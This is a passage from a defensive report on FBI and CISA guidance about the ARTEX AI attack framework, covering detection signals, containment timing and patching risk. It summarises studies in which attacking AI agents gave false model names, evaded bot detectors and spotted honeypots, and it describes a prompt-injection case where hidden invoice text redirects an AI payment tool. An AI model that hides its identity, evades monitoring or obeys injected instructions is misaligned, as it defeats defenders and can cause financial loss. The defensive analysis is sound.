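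An organisation's own staff can also set off alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on company computers. One version mistook git, a common tool for managing changes to code, for a probable agent. This could happen when a developer had set up the computer to use a company gateway to AI services.

Detecting a technique from the FLASH's table doesn't show whether an AI chose it. Anthropic noted that the espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the techniques, and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue behind the FBI's table does not yet cover that kind of coordination. Whether AI is involved hardly matters in the first minutes, because any confirmed intruder needs a response. Signs of automation mainly suggest that there is less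 time to respond.

### Traces that ARTEX leaves

The FBI says that the word "artex" may appear in file names or in a user agent, the label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. A browser's user agent usually includes the browser's name and version. The term "user agent" is much older than AI agents and is unrelated to them.

Other traces are related names with sequential numbers, and new accounts created within seconds of each other. An IT department that uses a script to add thirty new employees also produces both. A record of who requested the accounts should quickly show whether they are legitimate.

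Huntress adds "zz strings" and leaked "intent IDs" to the list of traces. The IDs are presumably labels that the framework uses to track its tasks. An operator may not know that these markers are visible, so they could be more useful than the tool's name. Now that Huntress has published them, anyone who maintains a copy of ARTEX can look for them in the code and remove them.

All these traces are most useful against careless attackers. The FBI warns that attackers may change their user agents after the first survey of a target. The new user agent may include the target's domain name and words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". A log search should therefore include the earliest visits, which may still show the original user agent. Words like "authorized" are no reason to exempt a visitor from checks, and they are suspicious if no one at the organisation ordered a security test.

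An agent can misidentify itself even when its operator hasn't asked for a disguise. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) ran attacking agents against decoy services that asked the agents which language model they used. The agents gave at least one false name in 32% of the runs, often that of an older model. Stealth features are also common in ordinary software. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) studied six AI web agents and found that all the open-source ones had ways of avoiding detection.

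Finding "artex" in a log is a good reason to investigate, although an authorised tester may have put it there. Its absence gives almost no assurance that an intrusion hasn't happened.

### What the 102 IP addresses can establish

An IP address is the number that identifies a computer or network on the internet. The December list contains 102 of them, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI associates them with attempts to map organisations' websites and APIs, examine their login systems and guess passwords.

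The list covers only a small part of the infrastructure that attackers could use. Even if every address on it had hosted an ARTEX console, the list would cover only about 1.2% of the 8,427 consoles that The Hacker News reported. The FBI also found scripts that sent password guesses through proxies, intermediary computers that hide a connection's origin. Those guesses would reach the target from the proxy's address, which may not be on the list. Cisco Talos says AI attack frameworks use residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections, so blocking such an address could shut out an innocent household.

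A match can also be a coincidence. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so an address that an attacker rented in October may belong to an accounting firm in December. The FBI therefore describes the list as "historically observed infrastructure" and advises organisations to compare it with current network records or other intelligence before they act. The list gives no dates for individual addresses, so it is hard to know whether a particular visit came before or after an address was reassigned.

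An outgoing connection from one of the organisation's own servers to a listed address is more worrying than an incoming one, because it could mean that an intruder's program is contacting its operator. Strangers constantly probe any server on the internet, so an incoming visit may have achieved nothing. Cisco Talos found other attack tools on addresses associated with ARTEX, including GoPhish, which sends deceptive emails. A search should therefore cover email and outgoing traffic as well as website visits.

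An organisation can use the list in three ways:

- **Search past logs.** This disrupts nobody and can reveal a break-in that has already happened. Older matches need particular care because the address may have had a different user at the time.
- **Raise an alert on new matches.** This is a sensible default for a public website. Someone must have time to examine the alerts, or they will pile up.
- **Block the addresses.** This can stop a known attacker immediately, but it can also cut off a customer, and the attacker can switch to another address. It is easier to justify on an administration page that outsiders have no reason to visit.

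A block on an address should have an end date. Otherwise, an organisation may still be blocking the address's new users years after the attacker has left.

### An invented example

Suppose a freight company's portal for hauliers handled 200,000 sessions in November, and 50 of them came from addresses on the FBI's list. The numbers in this example are invented.

One of the 50 sessions began at 02:14 on 12 November. Within 90 seconds, the visitor had queried 30 APIs and received 22 refusals, changing the request after most of them. It had also downloaded a file containing an old administrator password. Four seconds later, someone logged in with that password from a different address and created three numbered accounts. This sequence is strong evidence of an intrusion, although the address match alone proved little.

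Another session came from a listed address at a cloud provider. In the logs, the same visitor returns once every morning from 20 November, always signing in to one haulier's account and fetching the same two pages. The haulier confirms by phone that it rented the server on 20 November for its booking software, which fits the logs and clears the session.

After checking all 50 sessions, the company finds that 5 were attacks and 45 were harmless. It then considers a second signal, a run of refused requests, each followed within seconds by a changed version. This signal appears in 4 of the 5 attacks, in 3 of the 45 harmless matches and in 1% of harmless sessions overall. For simplicity, the table assumes there were no other attacks that month.

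| Condition for an alert | Attacks found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed address | 5 of 5 | 45 | 90% |
| Quickly changed requests | 4 of 5 | About 2,000 | 99.8% |
| Both | 4 of 5 | 3 | 43% |

Requiring both signals cuts the false-alarm rate from about 1 in 4,400 harmless sessions to 1 in 67,000. The rate was already low with the address list alone, but 90% of alerts were false because attacks were so rare. A product advertised as having a very low false-alarm rate may therefore still raise mostly false alarms.

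If the two signals were unrelated, 1% of the 45 harmless matches, or less than one session, would have shown the second one. The example has three because harmless scanners often run at the same hosting companies that attackers use. Real signals can overlap in this way, so multiplying their separate rates may make a combined rule look better than it is.

The combined rule also misses an attack in which the attacker had a working password and got in at the first attempt, so there were no refusals. The company could use the combined rule to decide when to wake someone at night, and staff could review the other 43 address matches the next morning.

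Researchers also use pairs of signals in practice. Censys' *AdaptixC2* describes how to find servers running AdaptixC2, one of the remote-control programs that the FBI saw attackers install alongside their use of ARTEX. The method relies on two independent features of the program's default settings. An operator who changes those settings could avoid detection, a weakness the ARTEX labels share.

### How well researchers can identify AI attackers

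The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) saw almost no observable difference between autonomous AI and AI under human direction in individual actions such as responding to a firewall. One expert expected autonomous attackers to stand out by not relying on other criminals for stolen passwords or infrastructure. The frameworks that Cisco Talos examined later that year don't fit this prediction because they use services that manage leaked credentials.

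Records of a real attack can also be ambiguous. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says the company's data on the ConnectWise attack are consistent with Microsoft's conclusion that an AI agent drove it. But Huntress describes the activity as an operator steering scripted tools, which attackers could also have done without an agent.

*PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) distinguished human from non-human activity with over 90% accuracy using only records of network connections. Up to one judgement in ten would still be wrong, and most non-human activity on a company network is legitimate. The researchers also used their findings to make a simulated user look more human, and an attacker could disguise automated activity in the same way.

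Detectors designed before AI agents became common can misclassify them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary and Osswald (2026) tested two systems that sorted website visitors into humans and bots. One mistook 39.1% of AI agents for people, and the other 34.5%. When the researchers added a separate category for AI agents, their models identified the agents perfectly in all 30 runs. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, since the researchers simulated the ordinary bots. The method also uses features such as cursor movements, which are missing when an attacker sends requests directly to an API.

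Other signals appear in network traffic. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied AI web agents through the timing of their traffic, details of their network connections and their behaviour in the browser. *FP-Agent* compared seven browsing agents with people and found that behaviour could identify the agents even from short periods of activity. Both studies concern ordinary browsing, so their results may not apply to attacks.

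Pasquini and colleagues tested agents during attacks. To get fake credentials from the researchers' decoy services, an agent first had to name its language model and, on some services, write short explanations. The researchers tried 15 models on seven kinds of task, such as collecting passwords or finding vulnerabilities. On the two services that collected both names and writing, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

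They also told six of the models to give a false name. Identification from declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while identification from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. This supports relying on behaviour more than on labels, as long as the defender can get the agent to write something, but an ordinary login page collects far less text than the experiment did.

These percentages measure how well the researchers could tell one AI model from another. Their experiments included no human attackers or conventional scanners, so the results don't show how often either would be mistaken for an AI. Trace, an earlier system that Pasquini and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. It identified the model family in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent ran, but it had to choose among only seven models, in one scenario.

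*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) reports that in 2,400 sessions in which AI agents attacked decoy industrial equipment, every agent read information from the equipment before trying to change anything. This pattern was visible from the traffic alone. The agents belonged to the researchers' test team, so some of the consistency may come from how the team set them up. A careful human intruder would also read information before changing anything.

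None of these studies measured how often the FBI's signs occur in harmless traffic on a working company network. An organisation can estimate this by running a proposed alert against a month of old logs and checking a sample of the matches.

Decoys avoid part of the problem because no customer or employee has a reason to use them. Decoys inside the network are especially useful because they don't attract the constant scanning that decoys on the open internet do. If someone logs in with a fake password stored there, that deserves immediate attention. But attackers can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when it had a list of clues, and in 19% without one.

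## How to reduce exposure and contain an attack that moves in hours

An alert does little good if the attacker finishes before anyone acts on it. The FBI's December PSA therefore gives advice on both reducing the ways attackers can get in and quickly cutting off those who do.

### Closing the ways in

The first step is to list everything reachable from the internet. The FBI wants this list to include the neglected portals and old services that ARTEX is good at finding.

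The PSA describes attackers collecting Certificate Transparency data, public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A portal with a certificate can appear there even if no web page links to it. A security team can search the same records for its own forgotten portals. Cloud bills and domain renewals are also worth checking, because someone is usually still paying for an abandoned system.

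Companies should take offline any system that nobody needs. Each remaining system needs a named owner, says Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert*. When a company's own programmers leave a password in a portal's code, no vendor will send a patch, so someone inside the company has to find and fix the mistake.

The next step is to restrict administrative interfaces, the pages and programs that staff use to control other systems. The FBI's examples include cloud administration consoles, backup platforms and the management pages of network equipment. It recommends allowing access only from trusted networks or through a dedicated connection. A guessed password is then useless to an outsider who can't reach the login page. This helps less against someone who has already broken into a computer on a trusted network.

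Machine credentials are the keys and tokens that programs use to sign in to other systems. The attackers in the ConnectWise case used one. Many of these credentials never expire, and their use looks like normal business activity. The FBI also wants organisations to replace them with short-lived tokens that permit only a specific task.

If the dental practice's backup program uses a token that lasts an hour, a thief who steals it at a random moment has half an hour on average to use it. That is much better than a permanent key, but at the pace Huntress recorded, about one command every 13 seconds, an agent could still run nearly 140 commands in that time. A short lifetime also achieves little if the thief can keep requesting new tokens. Narrow permissions limit what the commands can do. The backup program has to read the practice's email, but it doesn't need permission to create administrators.

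Security teams also have to monitor these credentials. Hogue-Spears told Todd that Microsoft's login service records sign-ins by applications separately from sign-ins by people, so a team that checks only the log for people could miss a stolen application credential. In the FLASH, the FBI advises searching for affected applications by ID number instead of display name.

Finally, the FBI recommends automated testing. Most organisations commission a penetration test only occasionally, and the result describes the network as it was that week. A mistake introduced at a random time goes undiscovered for an average of six months with yearly tests, and three or four days with weekly ones. Frequent tests are useful only if someone fixes the problems they find. They also need firm limits on what the software may attack, given how readily ARTEX strayed towards other companies' systems in Joensen's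 trial. The security team should know when each test runs, or it may mistake a real intrusion for a test.

These measures take staff and money. In *Examining FBI's New “Countershift” Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, called the recommendations in the FBI's Countershift campaign "solid" but said many American municipalities lack the resources to follow them. A town with one IT employee could reasonably start with ThreatRoundup's advice to list the systems exposed to the internet and deal with administration pages first.

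### Fixing the flaws on a path to something important

Organisations often fix the flaws with the highest severity scores first. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and mainly rates the flaw itself. It can't show which other systems an attacker could reach from a particular company's vulnerable machine.

The FBI advises organisations to eliminate exposures "directly on paths to critical systems and sensitive data" instead of working down a severity list, because AI-driven attacks quickly combine several small mistakes.

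Suppose the freight company from earlier finds three flaws. The figures in this example are invented.

| Flaw | Severity | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Password left in the code of the haulier portal | 4.3 | Access to the portal from the internet |
| Too many permissions on the portal's service account | 5.1 | Control of the dispatch system from the portal |
| Serious flaw in a label printer's software | 9.8 | Control of the printer, which is on a separate network with no internet connection |

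An attacker can use two of the three flaws in turn to get from the internet to the system that routes every lorry, but a list sorted by severity puts the third flaw, in the printer, first.

If there is a 30% chance that someone uses the password to enter the portal this year, and a 50% chance that the intruder then reaches the dispatch system, the chance of both is 15%. If losing the dispatch system would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $300,000. For the printer, a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss gives an expected loss of $200.

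Fixing either of the two minor flaws blocks this attack path. Removing the password is probably quicker, so the company should do that today. Reducing the service account's permissions is the better long-term protection, because it also limits an attacker who gets into the portal another way, such as through a zero-day.

This method depends on an accurate map. If a technician connected the printer to the office network to install a driver and forgot to disconnect it, the 9.8 flaw may be on a path after all. Severe flaws that look isolated can wait, but someone should check that they are isolated and eventually fix them.

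CISA had already moved federal agencies away from severity scores. In June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which ranks flaws by four factors:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw
- whether an attacker can automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attack gives

CISA's directive requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. It doesn't apply to federal contractors, but CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with any that run or support agency systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). In some cases agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because patching rarely removes an intruder, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not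 Severity* explains.

The directive's ranking is easier to apply than the FBI's advice because it doesn't require a map of the network. But it rates each flaw separately, and it deals with security updates. The freight company's two minor flaws have no update to install and would not appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so an organisation that follows only the directive could patch everything on time and still leave that path open.

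### Containing first and reviewing afterwards

The FBI wants "core containment actions" to run automatically, with security staff reviewing them afterwards. Its two examples are revoking credentials, so that they stop working, and isolating machines. Isolating a machine cuts its network connections, usually except for one that the security team uses to examine it.

The hypothetical timeline below assumes an intrusion that takes three hours, which Microsoft gave as the upper limit for the faster successful intrusions. The attack starts at 1 a.m., with one analyst on call.

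| Time | If people respond | If software responds first |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The attacker starts mapping the company's portals | The same |
| 01:40 | The attacker signs in with a password from a portal's code | The same |
| 02:10 | The attacker uses the portal's service account on a second server, which sets off an alert | The same |
| 02:11 | The alert waits for the analyst | Software revokes the service account and isolates both servers |
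| 02:40 | The analyst starts work | The analyst starts reviewing what the software did |
| 03:25 | The analyst confirms the intrusion and asks the servers' owner for permission to disconnect them | The analyst confirms the intrusion and looks for other stolen credentials |
| 04:00 | The attacker gains administrator access to the whole network | The attacker has no access to either server |
| 04:20 | With the owner's permission, the analyst disconnects the servers | The analyst starts restoring the portal |

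The manual response takes two hours and ten minutes from the alert, but the attacker needs only one hour and fifty minutes. By 04:20, disconnecting the two servers no longer solves the problem, because an attacker with administrator rights can create new accounts anywhere.

Much of the delay comes from asking for permission. If the company had authorised the analyst in advance to take the servers offline, they could have been down by about 03:35, some 25 minutes before the attacker became an administrator. An organisation that can't automate containment can still gain a lot by giving analysts this authority beforehand. Hogue-Spears suggests checking whether a change board, the committee that approves changes to systems, takes longer to sign off than an attack takes to succeed.

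Automatic containment depends on an alert, so it won't stop an intruder who doesn't trigger one. It may also miss some of the attacker's ways back in. The FBI lists several in the FLASH, including new credentials that attackers added to applications the victim already trusted. The later review has to look for these before anyone reconnects the servers.

Containment should also preserve evidence. According to Todd, the FBI warns against deleting a compromised cloud application as a first response, because that can destroy its settings and traces of the attacker's actions. Disabling it stops the attacker and leaves both intact. For the same reason, isolating a computer is usually better than switching it off, which erases its memory.

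### When containment stops real work

A poor trigger can cause a lot of downtime. Suppose each false alarm in the previous section's invented example takes the freight company's portal offline for 40 minutes. The rule that requires two signals raises 3 false alarms a month, so hauliers lose two hours of access. The address list alone raises 45, so they lose 30 hours. The rule about quickly changed requests raises about 2,000, enough to keep the portal offline all month.

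A rule reliable enough to alert an analyst can still be far too unreliable to shut anything down automatically. The company could first run a new rule for a month, only recording the actions the rule would have triggered.

Attackers can also trigger containment on purpose. If software locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock out the whole company by repeatedly entering the wrong one for each account. An attacker might do this to disrupt the business, or to keep the security team busy during an attack elsewhere. Attackers can also lock people out by accident. Most of Storm-0940's password guesses hit locked accounts, so some of the owners may have been unable to sign in.

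The best protection is to match the action to the evidence and to the cost of a mistake. One reasonable division looks like this:

| Action | What a false alarm stops | Who should start it |
|---|---|---|
| End one login session | One person, who signs in again | Software |
| Revoke a program's credential | One program, until it gets a new credential | Software, if staff have practised replacing it |
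| Isolate an office computer | One employee's work | Software |
| Isolate a shared server | Everyone who uses it | Software on strong evidence, otherwise the analyst on duty |
| Shut down the company's login system | Almost everyone | A named manager |

Strong evidence here means evidence an outsider can't easily fake, such as a login with a decoy password stored inside the network. A burst of strange requests is weaker evidence because anyone can produce one. A limit on how many machines the software can isolate per hour without a person's approval keeps one bad rule from disconnecting the whole company.

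Some systems need their own containment plans. Isolating a hospital's medication records, for example, could harm patients even if the alarm is genuine. The FBI's Countershift campaign urges organisations to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services, according to *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026). This suggests the bureau doesn't expect software to make every such decision alone.

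Even justified containment can disrupt service for days. ConnectWise didn't fully restore Cloud Backup until twelve days after it detected the breach. A plan that covers only the shutdown is incomplete, because customers will ask when the service is coming back.

### Why internal AI tools need a person's approval

The FBI asks organisations to involve people more in the use of their own AI tools. Any internal system that reads untrusted outside material should be unable to make payments, change records or alter system settings "without human validation".

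A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on in the same form, so it can mistake one for the other. This weakness is called prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, an invoice or a customer's support ticket, and the tool may follow them.

Suppose the freight company uses an AI tool to read and pay suppliers' invoices. An attacker sends an invoice with a notice that the supplier has a new bank account, written in white on a white background so that employees won't see it. If the tool can both update the supplier's record and make the payment, the money may be gone before anyone checks. The attacker doesn't need a password or a vulnerability in the company's network.

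The FBI says such tools must be "architecturally barred" from these actions, so instructing the model to always ask first isn't enough, because the hidden text might cause it to ignore that rule. In a safer design, the tool can prepare a payment, but its account has no permission to send one. Only an employee using a separate login can do that.

The employee also has to check the payment against something the attacker couldn't influence. The tool's own summary may repeat the false account number, so calling the supplier on a number already on file is a much better check than approving the summary. An employee who has to approve hundreds of routine payments a day will soon become careless, so the company should highlight new account details and unusual amounts.

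Automating containment makes more sense than automating payments, mainly because mistakes are easier to undo. Staff can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop in a few minutes, while a bank may never recover a payment to a criminal.

The two recommendations can still conflict. If the containment software is an AI tool that reads logs, its input can include text written by attackers, since a visitor can put almost anything in the user-agent field. Instructions hidden there might cause the tool to ignore an intrusion or isolate the wrong server. Fixed rules are safer for actions that run without approval, and a language model can help the analyst with the review.

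The FBI's advice fits a wider official effort. In May, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026).

### The cost of hurried patching

Installing patches quickly is the obvious defense against a system like exploit_agent, but a patch can break the software it is supposed to protect. A run of outages in November 2026 drew much more attention to this risk. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. McAfee (2026) reports in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide on 13 November, major banks had disruptions on 16 November, and the NSA's classified internal network failed on 17 November.

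*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the latest outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

The evidence that patching caused the outages is strongest for the NSA, because the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, publicly attributed its outage to patching. For the banks, the claim comes from a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages stemmed from fixes for weaknesses AI models had found. McAfee notes that the report relied on three anonymous sources. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the same claim, so the two articles do not independently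 confirm it. The FAA's problem was a network fault, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

More patches would cause more outages even if each patch were as reliable as before. TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the “Patch Apocalypse”* quotes an IT manager who remembers big vendors releasing a few dozen patches a month and says some, notably Microsoft, now release a thousand. If one patch in a thousand broke something important, an organisation that installed 30 a month would have a serious failure about once every three years, while one that installed 1,000 a month would have one about every month. Few organisations use all of a vendor's products, so most would see a smaller increase.

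Organizations need to patch quickly, and doing so can prevent more attacks than one popular statistic suggests. The journalist Nicole Perlroth, whom McAfee quotes, wrote that the "mean time to exploit" had fallen to minus seven days, or a week before a patch exists. A few early attacks can pull that average down a long way, even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would be minus seven days, but prompt patching could still prevent attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

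An organisation can reduce both risks by patching flaws on internet-facing systems, or on a path to something critical, within days and leaving most others for normal testing. Even an urgent patch can go to a few machines first, then to the rest an hour later if nothing breaks. Staff should know how to reverse the patch. If a patch isn't safe to install yet, CISA suggests taking the system offline or protecting it in another way.

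Old systems are harder to deal with because they may have no test copy and nobody who remembers how they work. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. Clayton has told Americans to expect more outages during such upgrades, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). Former security officials similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if staff aren't careful, according to DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026).

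### How CISA's guidance compares

CISA and the FBI agree on most of the basics. Both recommend putting fewer systems on the internet, limiting each account to the permissions it needs, and making fixes in order of risk.

The FBI and CISA differ mainly on who should contain an attack. CISA asks organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) accurately describes the guidance as a call for speed, but CISA doesn't ask for software to act first. In the timeline above, CISA's approach corresponds to the analyst who can disconnect the servers at 03:35. The FBI's approach stops the attacker more than an hour earlier but needs much more reliable alerts. The two approaches work well together if software takes the reversible actions that cause little disruption and authorised staff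 take the rest.

CISA recommends that organisations prepare by using multifactor authentication that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, which won't work on a fake login page. It also advises them to divide their networks into segments, so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another, and to send logs to a separate system where an intruder can't alter them.

CISA suggests watching for disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It asks organisations to rehearse their response to several kinds of incident, including stolen identities and leaked credentials. Staff should also practise copying disks and memory for investigators, which is difficult to learn during an attack.

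CISA's guidance doesn't cover short-lived machine credentials, automated testing or human approval for internal AI tools. An organisation that reads only one of the two documents would miss important advice.

### Reporting an incident to the FBI

A victim in the United States can contact the nearest FBI field office or file a report with the Internet Crime Complaint Center. ThreatRoundup advises including logs and details of the impact. Listing the affected accounts and the exact time and time zone of each suspicious login would also help investigators match the incident with others.

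The FBI also asks ARTEX victims to report signs that someone used AI services from their systems, according to Todd. These include outgoing connections to language-model providers and unexpected charges on an AI account. Some attackers steal access to AI services, so an unexpected charge may be the first thing a victim notices.

Many victims contact the FBI only after an attack is over, according to *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026). The Countershift campaign, which involves all 55 field offices and runs until 1 March 2027, is partly meant to change this. "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others," said the FBI's Brett Leatherman, as quoted in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026). For example, the FBI based some of the technical details in the December PSA on victims' reports.

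Reporting to the FBI may also help victims directly. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the FBI may already have a key to decrypt files locked by ransomware, and that it can send specialists or help remotely. The firm recommends checking the organisation's insurance policy when deciding whether to report promptly. It is best to check the policy before an incident, and to keep the FBI field office's phone number on paper in case the attack takes down email.

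Organizations should revoke stolen credentials without waiting for the FBI. Reporting an attack to the bureau doesn't replace any legal duty to notify regulators or customers, so the response plan should name someone to handle those notices while the technical staff deal with the intruder.
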